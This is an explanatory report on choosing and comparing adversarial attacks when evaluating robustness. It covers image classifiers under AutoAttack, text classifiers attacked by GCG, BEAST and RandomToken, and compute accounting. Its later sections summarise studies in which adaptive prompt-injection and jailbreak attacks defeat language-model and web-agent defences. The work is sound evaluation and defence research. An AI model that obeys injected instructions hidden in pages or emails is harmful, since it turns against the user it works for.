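Yao and colleagues tested the program on 24 defended classifiers. On ten of them, it lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more than AutoAttack did, and it did about as well or slightly better on most of the others. The two largest improvements needed extra computation. One was on an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. AutoAttack lowered its robust accuracy to 64.91%, and the ordinary search lowered it to 63.56%. When they allowed each attack 30 seconds per image, the search found one that lowered it to 17.70%, but that attack took 38 hours to run.

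On five leading adversarially trained classifiers, the program's results differed from AutoAttack's by at most 0.08 points. The attacks it found for them were all variants of APGD. They ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as AutoAttack, excluding the search, which took nine to 13 hours for each classifier. With the search included, a single evaluation took longer than AutoAttack. A search makes more sense for an unusual defence, or when the evaluator will use the resulting attack many times.

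The program can only recombine the parts it has. On one defence, a known gradient-free attack called NES reduces robust accuracy to 0.16%. When Yao and colleagues removed NES from the program's parts, it found a substitute that reduced robust accuracy to 2.31%. They expect that experts will still be needed to invent new kinds of attack. More recently, *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents can automate the search for new attack algorithms against language models.

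### What to write down before the main evaluation

Once the main evaluation has begun, an evaluator who hopes for a particular result can find reasons to change the attack. Writing the choice down first makes such changes visible. For the constructed pilot, the record might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Attack pool | A, B and C, including any that the main evaluation will leave out |
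| Versions | Library, release, loss, iterations, restarts and seeds for each attack |
| Cost limit | 200 queries per image |
| Selection rule | The combination that breaks the most pilot images within the limit; if two are within two images of each other, the cheaper one |
| Inputs | All 10,000 test images, identified by their hashes and including those already misclassified |
| Condition for reopening | A different attack breaks at least three of 100 randomly chosen survivors |

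Under this rule, the evaluator would run A and C for 100 queries each, since together they break 106 of the 200 images and just fit the limit.

The name of an attack does not identify its version, so two papers that both report "AutoAttack" may have run different attacks. According to a copy of AutoAttack's release notes on ecosyste.ms, its developers added a version for ℓ1 in March 2021 and automatic checks in September 2021 for cases where the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient. Croce and Hein had already used different settings for classifiers with a random component, including untargeted losses and only 1,000 iterations of Square Attack.

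The condition for reopening the choice needs a numeric threshold, or the evaluator can always argue that a warning sign was too small to matter. The spot check in the table takes little compute and roughly estimates the error. If robust accuracy in the main evaluation is 47% and a new attack succeeds on five of 100 images that survived the original attacks, the reported figure is probably at least two points too high. The evaluator should then find out why the original attacks failed on those five images before choosing a replacement.

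An evaluator who revisits the choice of attacks should only add to it. Adversarial examples from abandoned attacks still count, so the revised robust accuracy on the same images cannot be higher than the original. If the evaluation compares several classifiers, any added attack has to run on all of them. Otherwise a classifier would look weaker just because it was tested with more attacks.

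## Comparing attacks on text classifiers

Spam and moderation filters classify text, and many are now language models with a new final layer that outputs class scores. A pilot comparison on such a classifier goes through the same stages as one on an image classifier, but working with text changes which attacks can run, what counts as a success and how many resources the pilot needs.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran three attacks on text classifiers with between 7.6 million and about 14 billion parameters. The study appeared in the 2025 proceedings of ICML, a machine learning conference. They studied how robustness changes with model size and compute, but because they ran several attacks on the same classifiers, their work also shows what an evaluator has to decide before comparing attacks on text.

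### Replacing tokens instead of shifting pixels

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attack on text has to replace, insert or delete whole tokens, whereas an attack on an image can make a small change to a pixel, such as brightening it from 0.42 to 0.43. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, far too many to try them all.

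Gradients can still narrow the search, because the model first turns each token into a vector of numbers. If e is the vector of the current token and e′ that of a possible replacement, the gradient gives an estimate of how the loss L would change:

**L(e′) − L(e) ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇L(e)**

The estimate is reliable only close to e, and e′ may be far away. Suppose the loss on the straight line between them is 1 + 2t − 3t², where t is 0 at the current token and 1 at the replacement. The slope at t = 0 is 2, so the estimated rise is 2, but the loss actually falls from 1 to 0. Gradient attacks on text therefore use the gradient to shortlist replacements, then run the classifier on each resulting text to check whether the loss rises.

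Most queries in this kind of gradient-based attack are forward passes, as in a random search. The attack pool should therefore include a random search with the same number of forward passes, to show whether the gradients help.

The perturbation budget is also harder to set. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox for testing language models, notes that text has no natural counterpart to an ℓp budget, because realistic attackers can usually write almost anything. Evaluators can limit how many tokens an attack adds and where, but they often plot success against compute instead of ε. A success rate is then hard to interpret without the compute used, since a classifier that loses 30% of its correct answers after ten steps of an attack is much weaker than one that loses 30% after 1,000.

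Some attacks that appear to succeed cannot occur in practice. An attack may operate directly on a list of tokens, but a real attacker has to type text, which the system splits into tokens again. The system may then read the tokens "rob" and "ust" as the single token "robust", and the classifier may give a different answer. *AdversariaLLM* describes attacks that succeed on token lists but cannot be triggered with text. The evaluator should convert each result to text, run the complete classifier on it and count only the errors that remain.

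### When a change alters the correct answer

Adding "not" to a film review can turn praise into criticism. If the classifier changes its answer too, it has made no error, so the attack is not a valid success, just as an image change that exceeds the budget is not. Counting such cases favours the attacks that change the meaning most.

Suppose attack S changes the classifier's prediction on 120 of 200 texts and attack T does so on 100. A reader finds that S's edits moved 30 of its 120 texts into the other class, while T's edits did this to only four. The ranking then reverses, because S has 90 valid successes and T has 96. As with a judge's errors, the evaluator should check a random sample from each attack separately. The per-example worst case needs even more care because every added attack brings its own invalid successes, and the most important texts to check are those on which only one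 attack succeeded.

Another solution is to allow only changes that are unlikely to affect the correct answer. Howe and colleagues let their attacks only append a short string of tokens. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), a post about the same project, they point out that a spam email remains spam with a few extra tokens at the end. In two of their tasks, the correct answer is guaranteed not to change because the classifier is instructed to ignore anything after the relevant words. For the others, they checked a random sample by hand. This restriction narrows the threat model, and they leave synonyms and rephrasing to future work.

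Attacks that substitute words need to be checked for meaning as well as success. *LBA* (2026) compares attacks that have access only to the classifier's final label, on targets including the language model BERT. It uses GPT-4o to label the altered texts and to judge whether each one is fully understandable. GPT-4o can make mistakes, so its labels need the same spot checks as any other judge's.

*LBA* compares the attacks under tiny, tight and moderate query budgets and scores the altered texts on similarity and fluency. On BERT with the tiny budget, its new attack reduced the share of changed words by 56% on average relative to the competing attacks, and reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text, by 48%. Such averages can mislead when each attack succeeds on different texts, because an attack that breaks only the easiest ones needs few changes. A fairer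 comparison would average over only the texts that both attacks broke and also report each attack's success rate.

### What one step costs

Query budgets like those in *LBA* come close to equal compute when attacks do little besides querying the target. They leave out any helper model that proposes changes, and they treat a query on a long text as equal to one on a short text. Counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation, includes both. For a model with N parameters and a text of D tokens, the usual approximation is:

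**forward pass ≈ 2ND FLOPs**

Howe and colleagues count a backward pass as 4ND, the usual figure for training. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) counts 2ND when the backward pass only has to reach the inputs, since an attack does not need gradients for the model's weights. The lower figure is consistent with counting a forward pass and a backward pass as one query each. An attack that makes one forward and one backward pass per step uses 6ND of compute per step under the first count and 4ND under the second.

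The choice of how to count compute hardly matters for the gradient attack that Howe and colleagues used. Each step computes one gradient and tests 128 candidate texts, so the total is 262ND or 260ND. But if an evaluator takes compute figures for two attacks from different papers, the difference in counting methods alone could make the figures differ by up to 50%.

The cost of a step varies much more between attacks than between conventions. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) gives average costs on an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, Llama 3.1:

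| Attack | FLOPs per step | Equivalent number of 256-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 9.7 × 10¹³ | 26 |
| BEAST | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 58 |
| GCG | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 87 |
| AutoDAN | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 421 |

PAIR and AutoDAN use a language model to rewrite the attack text, so the amount of compute they use depends on which model the evaluator chooses. If both ran for the same number of steps, AutoDAN would use 16 times as much compute as PAIR.

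*Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which also concerns models that generate text, argues for FLOPs as the common scale because they cover gradient steps, helper models and queries to the target. It adds that FLOPs can be converted to energy, running time and money with a conversion factor, so attacks rank the same on each measure. That holds only if every attack uses the hardware equally well. An attack that generates tokens one after another can take longer than one that tests the same amount of text in large batches. It is safer to record queries, running time and FLOPs separately for each attack, as *AdversariaLLM* does, also because an attacker who pays a company for each query has a different limit from one who runs the model at home.

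Even a small pilot can take hours on a large model. Ten steps of GCG on a 200-token text take about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs on a classifier with 11.6 billion parameters. On 200 texts, at a sustained 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, the run takes about 3.4 hours. The same run on a 7.6-million-parameter classifier takes eight seconds. If an evaluator has enough compute for only 50 texts, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, which is small enough to rule out a very weak attack but too large to separate two good ones.

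### Three attacks on two families of models

Howe and colleagues used two families of language models. Pythia comes in ten sizes that share a design and were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, which makes it well suited to studying size. Qwen2.5 is newer and more capable, but its training is less transparent. They replaced each model's final layer with a classification layer and trained it on 20,000 examples per task. All six tasks have two classes:

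| Task | Question for the classifier |
|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? |
| IMDB | Is this film review positive? |
| Helpful | In which of two conversations is the assistant more helpful? |
| Harmless | In which of two conversations is the assistant more harmless? |
| PasswordMatch | Are these two passwords the same? |
| WordLength | Is the first word longer than the second? |

Pythia models faced all six tasks, while Qwen2.5 models faced Spam and Harmless.

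Each attack appends tokens to the input. RandomToken chooses them at random and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) improves a string step by step, using gradients to shortlist replacement tokens. BEAST uses beam search to build the string one token at a time, keeping the best few versions. GCG needs full access to the model, while the other two need only its outputs. Howe and colleagues chose these attacks because they are simple and powerful. More specialised attacks might have produced results specific to one method.

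The attack success rate was measured only on inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. Otherwise, a mistake on an attacked input could reflect a lack of ability instead of a lack of robustness. The inputs are therefore the same for every attack on a given classifier, but they differ between classifiers of different sizes, which get different inputs right.

The restriction does not remove lucky guesses. On Harmless, the smallest Pythia model was right on as few as 59.4% of inputs, when random guessing would be right on half. If the model knew some answers and guessed the rest, about two-thirds of its correct answers were guesses. Such answers should be easy for any attack to overturn, so a high success rate on this task is weak evidence that the attack is good.

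Howe and colleagues ran at least three seeds per classifier and plotted the median with the lowest and highest results.

### Where the attacks agree about model size

Under GCG, larger Pythia models were more robust on average. On IMDB, the attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% against the smallest model to under 20% against the largest. But the trend was irregular. On Spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and size made no difference on WordLength. The pattern was similar but weaker under RandomToken and BEAST. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size improved robustness on Harmless but not on Spam under both GCG and BEAST.

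The attacks agreed less about how quickly extra compute pays off. Howe and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the odds of success. With ρ as the success rate and κ as attack compute:

**log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a · log₁₀ κ + b**

The slope a measures the return on compute, since ten times the compute multiplies the odds by 10ᵃ. With a = 0.5, an attack that succeeds on 10% of inputs would reach about 26%. A smaller slope is better for the defender. The table gives the reported effect of a larger model on this slope, with a dash where they report no result:

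| Models and task | GCG | RandomToken | BEAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Spam | Smaller | Smaller | Larger |
| Pythia, IMDB | Smaller | Smaller | – |
| Pythia, Helpful | Smaller | Smaller | – |
| Pythia, Harmless | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Pythia, PasswordMatch | Little effect | Smaller | – |
| Pythia, WordLength | Little effect | Larger | – |
| Qwen2.5, Spam | Smaller | – | Larger |
| Qwen2.5, Harmless | Unclear | – | Smaller |

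On Spam, in both model families, an evaluator who ran only GCG would conclude that extra compute helps an attacker less against larger spam filters, while one who ran only BEAST would conclude that it helps more. Howe and colleagues call the BEAST result unexpected. They also warn that the fitted lines can be misleading. When GCG attacked Qwen2.5 models on Harmless, larger models seemed to resist extra compute better, but the fitted trend suggested the opposite.

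The study cannot show why the attacks gave different results, because they differed in several ways. BEAST had a larger perturbation budget, adding 25 tokens while GCG and RandomToken added 10. It also drew its tokens from a small language model, and its settings were weaker than those its inventors used. A pilot meant to rank these attacks would have to give them all the same number of tokens.

An evaluator can also use the slopes from a pilot to estimate roughly when a trailing attack would overtake the leader. Suppose that at the pilot's compute limit, attack X succeeds on 20% of inputs with a slope of 0.3, and attack Y on 10% with a slope of 0.6. If both slopes stay the same, Y overtakes X at about 15 times that compute, when both succeed on 36% of inputs. An evaluator who plans a much longer main evaluation should test this prediction on a few texts before dropping Y.

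### Attack strengths that differ by task

Howe and colleagues varied the strength of GCG by task, running ten steps on IMDB, Spam and PasswordMatch but only two on WordLength, Helpful and Harmless. They did this to keep attack success rates away from 0% and 100%, where the models would all score the same.

This choice works for comparing models within a task but limits comparisons between tasks. If two steps break 60% of inputs on Harmless and ten break 50% on Spam, the Harmless classifier is weaker, because eight more steps could only raise the 60%. With the percentages swapped, either classifier could be weaker.

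Differences in the number of texts tested also affect comparisons between attacks. RandomToken made up to 1,280 attempts on every task, and BEAST tested about 1,200 texts in its 25 steps. GCG, with 128 candidates per step, tested 1,280 texts on the first three tasks but only 256 on the others. The three attacks can therefore be compared at roughly equal numbers of texts on the first three tasks. On the other three, GCG's lead over RandomToken would understate what its gradients contribute, since RandomToken could make five times as many attempts.

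Plotting success at every step avoids the problem, and Howe and colleagues do this too. They also estimate how much compute an attack needs to reach a fixed success rate, such as 2%. If GCG has broken 1% of inputs after three steps and 4% after four, interpolation puts 2% at 3.33 steps. An attack may break 2% of inputs even on a strongly defended classifier, so the measure rarely runs into a limit. But with 500 inputs, the measure depends on at most the ten easiest to break, and an attack that breaks those quickly may do poorly on the rest.

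### Cost as a share of pretraining, and a counting error

To compare models of different sizes, Howe and colleagues divided attack compute by the compute used to pretrain the model. They estimated pretraining compute as 6N FLOPs per training token, where N is the number of parameters. For Pythia's 300 billion tokens, this gives 1.8 × 10¹² × N FLOPs. Ten steps of GCG on a 200-token text use about 524,000 × N FLOPs, which is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ of the pretraining compute for every Pythia model, because N cancels.

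The measure works less well across model families. Howe and colleagues estimated 18 trillion training tokens for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 10.5 trillion for the others, since the exact numbers are not public. As a share of training compute, the same ten attack steps are then a 60th of what they would be for Pythia for the smallest model, and a 35th for the others. A Qwen2.5 classifier could look much easier to attack only because its developers trained it on more text. In a pilot on a single classifier, dividing by training compute doesn't change how the attacks compare, since every attack's compute is divided by the same number.

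The apparent effect of model size also depends on whether attack effort is measured in FLOPs or steps. Larger models in both families always took more FLOPs to attack, because each query uses more compute. Larger Pythia models also took more steps to break, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number.

Howe and colleagues report that their code sometimes counted too few FLOPs when an evaluation ran on several GPUs. This affected only the 11.6-billion-parameter Pythia model. The same number of steps should use the same share of pretraining compute at every model size, so they corrected this model's Spam results by rescaling its FLOP count until that share matched the other sizes.

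The correction is reasonable, but it assumes the equality instead of confirming it with an accurate count. In a pilot, an error like this would favour whichever attack needed several processors. To catch it, an evaluator can estimate each attack's computation from the number of steps, candidates and tokens, and compare the estimate with the recorded figure. Another quick test is to run one small job on a single processor and again on several, since both runs should record the same total.

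### Which attack to use for training

Howe and colleagues used GCG as their main attack and for most of their adversarial training. They ran it on each input separately, which makes it stronger than searching for one string that works on many inputs. During training they increased its strength from 8 steps to 64, because classifiers soon learned to resist an attack of fixed strength, which then produced few new errors to train on.

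The other attacks served as a check on this choice. Classifiers trained against GCG also became more resistant to BEAST, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off. Training against RandomToken, at 1,024 to 2,048 attempts per input, gave only weak protection against GCG. Across two tasks, only one of those classifiers brought GCG's success rate below 50%. Howe and colleagues could not tell whether the protection was weak because RandomToken is a different kind of attack or because it is a weaker one. Training against RandomToken at several strengths, up to one that matches GCG's success rate, would help distinguish the two explanations.

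They also moved the added tokens from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through. Training against GCG made even the smallest classifiers more resistant to the moved tokens on Spam, but it did not do so for the smallest Qwen2.5 classifier on Harmless. A classifier trained this way may have learned mainly to discount the last few tokens, so an evaluator should vary the position of the added text as well as the attack.

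## How the choice of attack changes the conclusion

A badly chosen attack can mislead readers about how robust a classifier is, which of several classifiers is most robust, and whether a training method worked. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who retested published defences with stronger attacks.

### How robust a classifier is

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Of the 49 classifiers without a random component, 48 were less robust than their developers had reported. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used a version of PGD with 180 restarts. Robust accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 13 of the 49 classifiers, and by more than 30 points for eight. It also fell by more than 10 points in seven of nine further tests on randomised defences.

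These results are now old, and the defences were not a random sample, since some developers did not supply their models. The median fall was only about four points, so not every paper was badly wrong. Some of the smaller differences may have come from the choice of images, because some developers had used only part of the test set.

The large falls show how much depended on the attack. The table compares two of the classifiers that fell furthest with one that Madry and colleagues trained with PGD. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10:

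| Classifier | Developers' figure | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB, targeted | Square Attack | Worst case over all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taghanaki and colleagues, MNIST | 64.25% | 30.50% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Madry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

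The strongest and weakest attacks were 40 points apart on Wang and Zhang's classifier. The three gradient-based attacks were within half a point of each other on Madry and colleagues' classifier, so an evaluator could have picked any of those three and reached nearly the same conclusion.

For Wang and Zhang's classifier and four other CIFAR-10 classifiers in the study, the developers' own figure was within four points of the result for APGD with cross-entropy, but 23 to 40 points above the worst case. One would expect this if the developers had relied on attacks with that loss, but the figures alone are not proof that they did.

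Independent testing is of limited use if the new evaluator chooses an attack with the same weakness as the original one, because it will miss the same error. APGD with cross-entropy gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for only 21 of the 49 classifiers, while targeted DLR did so for 45.

The maintainers of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, try to catch such cases. Scionis and colleagues report that the leaderboard still ranked classifiers with AutoAttack in 2026. *RobustBench* (2021), by the maintainers Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, sets out their rules for doubtful entries. They run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the developers' results. If Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, the software prints a warning. The maintainers then flag the entry, try an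 adaptive attack and invite others to do the same. A separate column shows the lowest robust accuracy from any evaluation.

In 2021, only the k-winners-take-all classifier had a flag. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one reduced it further, to 7.40%. AutoAttack had therefore removed most, but not all, of the overestimate.

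A defence that stopped both Square Attack and the gradient attacks would not trigger the warning. RobustBench reduces this risk by excluding classifiers that have zero gradients, make random predictions or run an optimisation loop for each prediction. Croce and colleagues accept that this may bias the leaderboard, since the restrictions also exclude good defences of these types.

### Which classifier is more robust

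Attacks can rank classifiers incorrectly when they overestimate the robust accuracy of some much more than others, as the 2020 study found. Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The two with the highest reported robust accuracies, 68.7% and 66.9%, came 17th and 22nd under AutoAttack, and the one with the third-highest came first. Seven classifiers had higher reported accuracies than Madry and colleagues' older classifier but scored below it under AutoAttack.

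Using only one weak attack could badly distort the ranking. The ResNet-110 trained with its developers' own loss came first of the 25 models under APGD with cross-entropy, but last in the worst case over all four attacks.

Dong, Fu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020), found similar changes across a wider range of attackers. They tested eight CIFAR-10 classifiers and eight ImageNet ones, using the same attack settings for every classifier on a dataset. The table shows robust accuracy for four of the CIFAR-10 classifiers at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training, and random self-ensemble averages predictions over random noise added inside the network. NES and NATTACK see only the classifier's scores and could make up to 20,000 queries:

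| Attack | Adversarial training with PGD | TRADES | Ensemble Diversity | Random self-ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.0% | 60.9% | 56.0% | 29.0% |
| BIM | 48.3% | 56.8% | 12.2% | 23.5% |
| NES | 65.5% | 66.7% | 12.1% | 79.7% |
| NATTACK | 48.6% | 55.8% | 2.4% | 48.6% |

Under FGSM, Ensemble Diversity looks exactly as robust as adversarial training with PGD. Under BIM, which uses the same gradients in smaller steps, Ensemble Diversity is 36 points behind. Random self-ensemble ranks first under NES and third under BIM.

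Random self-ensemble leads under NES mostly because NES fails against it. NATTACK also sees only scores and has the same query limit, but it reduces the classifier's accuracy to 48.6%, below that of TRADES. Dong and colleagues suggest that the random predictions make NES's estimated gradients useless.

These figures are better evidence about the attacks than about the exact level of robustness. Croce and colleagues point out that the study left out some of the strongest attacks and in a few cases gave higher robustness than the original papers. For TRADES, for example, the developers reported 56.43%, Dong and colleagues measured 56.8% with BIM, and Croce and Hein got 53.08% with AutoAttack at almost the same ε.

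### When the order changes with ε instead

The order of two classifiers can also change when the evaluator picks a different ε. At a fixed ε, each classifier has one true robust accuracy. If two attacks order the classifiers differently, at least one attack has missed errors, and a better attack can show which order is correct. Between two values of ε, the true order itself may change, and even a perfect attack would show the change.

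Suppose classifier F has a true robust accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.02 and 20% at ε = 0.06, while classifier G has 60% and 35%. F is more robust to small changes and G to large ones. Improving the attack won't show which classifier is better, because that depends on the size of change the evaluator cares about.

Dong and colleagues found that, against the same white-box attacks, TRADES was more accurate than adversarial training with PGD at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at ε = 0.15. They therefore recommend reporting the whole robustness curve. They also recommend plotting accuracy against the number of iterations or queries, since changing that number can also change which classifier is more accurate.

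Scionis and colleagues isolated the effect of ε by using the same attack, AutoAttack, to rank 20 CIFAR-10 defences at ten values of ε. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places in the ranking. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, all ten defences moved by at least two places.

The choice of defences partly explains the movement. The 20 include classifiers trained against ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, so their curves have different shapes. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a classifier trained only against ℓ∞ changes kept 71.1% accuracy, while one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together kept 58.9%. At larger budgets, the order reversed. Similarly trained classifiers might change places less often. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair change places beyond the standard ε.

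Their results also allow a comparison of attacks at a fixed ε. At the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, replacing AutoAttack with their 12,000-query combination changes the rank of only five of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences, none by more than two places. The largest change depends partly on a lead of one image in 1,000. When both sets of attacks are strong, the choice between them therefore affects the order much less than the choice of ε does. This does not hold when one of the attacks is weak, as shown by the ResNet-110 that fell from first place to last.

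To avoid picking a single ε, Scionis and colleagues propose ranking defences by a Defense Optimality Index. For each image, they take the largest of the smallest successful changes found for the different defences. These distances form the curve of an imaginary classifier that is as robust on every image as the best defence in the pool. The index divides the area under a defence's own curve by the area under this imaginary one:

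**index = area under the defence's curve / area under the best-defence curve**

Ranking defences by the index instead of at a single budget can change which one comes first. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, two CIFAR-10 defences tied for first with 67.8%, ahead of a third with 66.5%. The third had the highest index, 87.7% against 83.8% and 83.7%, because it was more robust over the curve as a whole. It ranked 13th, 14th and 16th under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, so evaluators still have to choose a norm. The index also gives weight to values of ε that may not matter to a particular user, and it depends on which defences are in the pool.

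### Whether training made a classifier robust

A developer who trains a classifier against an attack and then tests it with the same attack can easily overstate the improvement. Training rewards the classifier for defeating that attack. It can do so by removing errors, or by moving them to places where the attack does not look. Measured robust accuracy rises in both cases:

**measured gain = gain in true robust accuracy + rise in the share of inputs whose errors the attack misses**

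Suppose that before training, 5% of images have no error within ε and the attack misses the errors on another 5%, so measured robust accuracy is 10%. After training, 20% have no error within ε and the attack misses the errors on another 40%, so measured robust accuracy is 60%. The developer reports a gain of 50 points, but true robust accuracy rose by only 15 points.

The size of the overstatement depends on the attack used in training. Madry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifier with PGD, which found new adversarial examples throughout training. The classifier's robust accuracy is only 0.7 points lower in the worst case over all four attacks than under APGD with cross-entropy, which uses the same loss as the training attack.

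A model trained on a fixed collection of attacks can resist the attacks in a benchmark and still fail against one adapted to its defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested MetaSecAlign, a language model trained to resist prompt injections. These are instructions hidden in a web page, email or other material that the model reads while working for a user. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents with a fixed set of injections. In the same setting, an attack adapted to the defence succeeded in 96% of cases.

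This case differs slightly from testing on the training attack, because the 2% comes from a public benchmark instead of the model's own training examples. It still shows that success against a fixed set of attacks can disappear almost completely when the attack changes. Nasr and colleagues compare it to early work on images, where training on weak or precomputed adversarial examples also failed to protect against new ones. They add that even running a strong attack during training protects only against the kinds of change that attack could make.

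That last point matters for claims that robustness carries over to other threat models. Dong and colleagues found that classifiers trained with PGD under ℓ∞ also did well under ℓ2. Results from Scionis and colleagues support this for ℓ2, but their CIFAR-10 classifiers trained against ℓ∞ changes lost most of their accuracy under ℓ1. A developer who tested only ℓ∞ and ℓ2 would overestimate how general the improvement was.

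A fair test of a training method compares classifiers trained with and without it under a strong attack that was not used in training.

### Defences for language models

MetaSecAlign is one of 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections that Nasr and colleagues tested. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which add instructions or markers to the text a model reads. Adaptive attacks succeeded against both more than 95% of the time.

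Four of the 12 defences are detectors that classify text as safe or unsafe, so they are directly comparable to spam and moderation filters. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard.

The figures do not show that PIGuard is the best of the four. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they judged most likely to work on each defence, rather than running every attack on every defence. They also followed each defence's original test procedure where possible, and say that the numbers are not necessarily comparable across defences. A lower figure may mean a stronger defence, an easier benchmark or a less suitable attack. The study is much better evidence that each defence can fail, since a successful attack proves this without any comparison between defences. Nasr and colleagues checked by hand that the attacks had not merely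 exploited the scoring.

One comparison isolates the effect of the attacker's knowledge. Against a defence called MELON, the attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it. Keeping the design secret would therefore have lowered the success rate, but most attacks would still have succeeded.

Even the adaptive attacks missed some failures. The automated search succeeded in 69% of selected scenarios, while the more than 500 people in a public competition together succeeded in all of them. The two groups of attacks did not involve equal effort, but the comparison shows that the automated results were still too favourable to the defences.

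Part of the problem may lie in the test inputs. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) note in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that several earlier studies relied mainly on a single injected instruction. Using a wider range of tasks and instructions, Jia and colleagues found that three training-based defences were vulnerable even to existing attacks, and that adaptive attacks were more successful. An evaluator who improves only the attack could therefore miss a weakness that more varied inputs would reveal.

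He, Wang and colleagues (June 2026) found a smaller gap in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defences and an undefended model, and for each recorded the highest success rate that any attack reached. On a small Qwen3 model, these rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a Llama 3.1 model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Fixed attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks had success rates of up to 50.0%.

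These figures come from different sets of cases as well as different attacks. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40, which they call a vulnerable subset. If this subset has a higher share of cases that were already easy to attack, some of the gap would appear even without a better attack. Suppose fixed attacks succeed on 84 of the 420 cases, or 20%. If 20 of the 40 selected cases come from those 84, fixed attacks would already succeed on half of the subset. Running both kinds of attack on the same 40 cases would show how much the attack contributed. The 50% figure is also imprecise because it comes from so few cases, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 35% to 65%.

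He and colleagues report that each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against their own defence, which they have an interest in promoting. That figure is more informative than one from fixed attacks alone, but it still depends on how well the six attacks searched. The defences MetaSecAlign and MELON did much better in He and colleagues' tests than in those of Nasr and colleagues, where attack success rates exceeded 90%. The two studies used different models, attacks and amounts of computation, so either set of results could change with another attack.

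The most recent results concern AI agents that use websites on a person's behalf. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 defence configurations for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that also read the page's code. Adaptive attacks led the agents to complete the attacker's goal in an average of 91.87% of cases with screenshots alone and 91.99% with both screenshots and code.

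### The case for a weaker attack

A reasonable objection to these re-evaluations is that few real attackers have the model's parameters, the defence's source code and a cluster of processors. If most people who attack a spam filter copy a known trick, then testing with known tricks may predict the filter's performance better than testing with the strongest attack in the literature. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, saying that detectors can still be useful because they block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

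Nasr and colleagues also placed almost no limit on computation, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Someone choosing a filter may care about the difficulty. Dong and colleagues describe two classifiers that an attack reduces to zero accuracy, one after 10 iterations and the other after 100, and they count the second as more resistant to that attack. Nasr and colleagues would give this difference little weight, because they do not consider a defence secure if ordinary hardware can break it in a day.

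The disagreement is partly about what an attacker gains. If a spammer earns a tenth of a cent from each message that gets through but must spend one cent on computation for each, the attack loses money even if every message gets through. If the same message works on 1,000 recipients, the computation costs a thousandth of a cent per recipient and the attack is profitable. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks which had succeeded against one web agent also worked on others without further optimisation, so an attacker can sometimes reuse an attack without paying again for the computation needed to find it.

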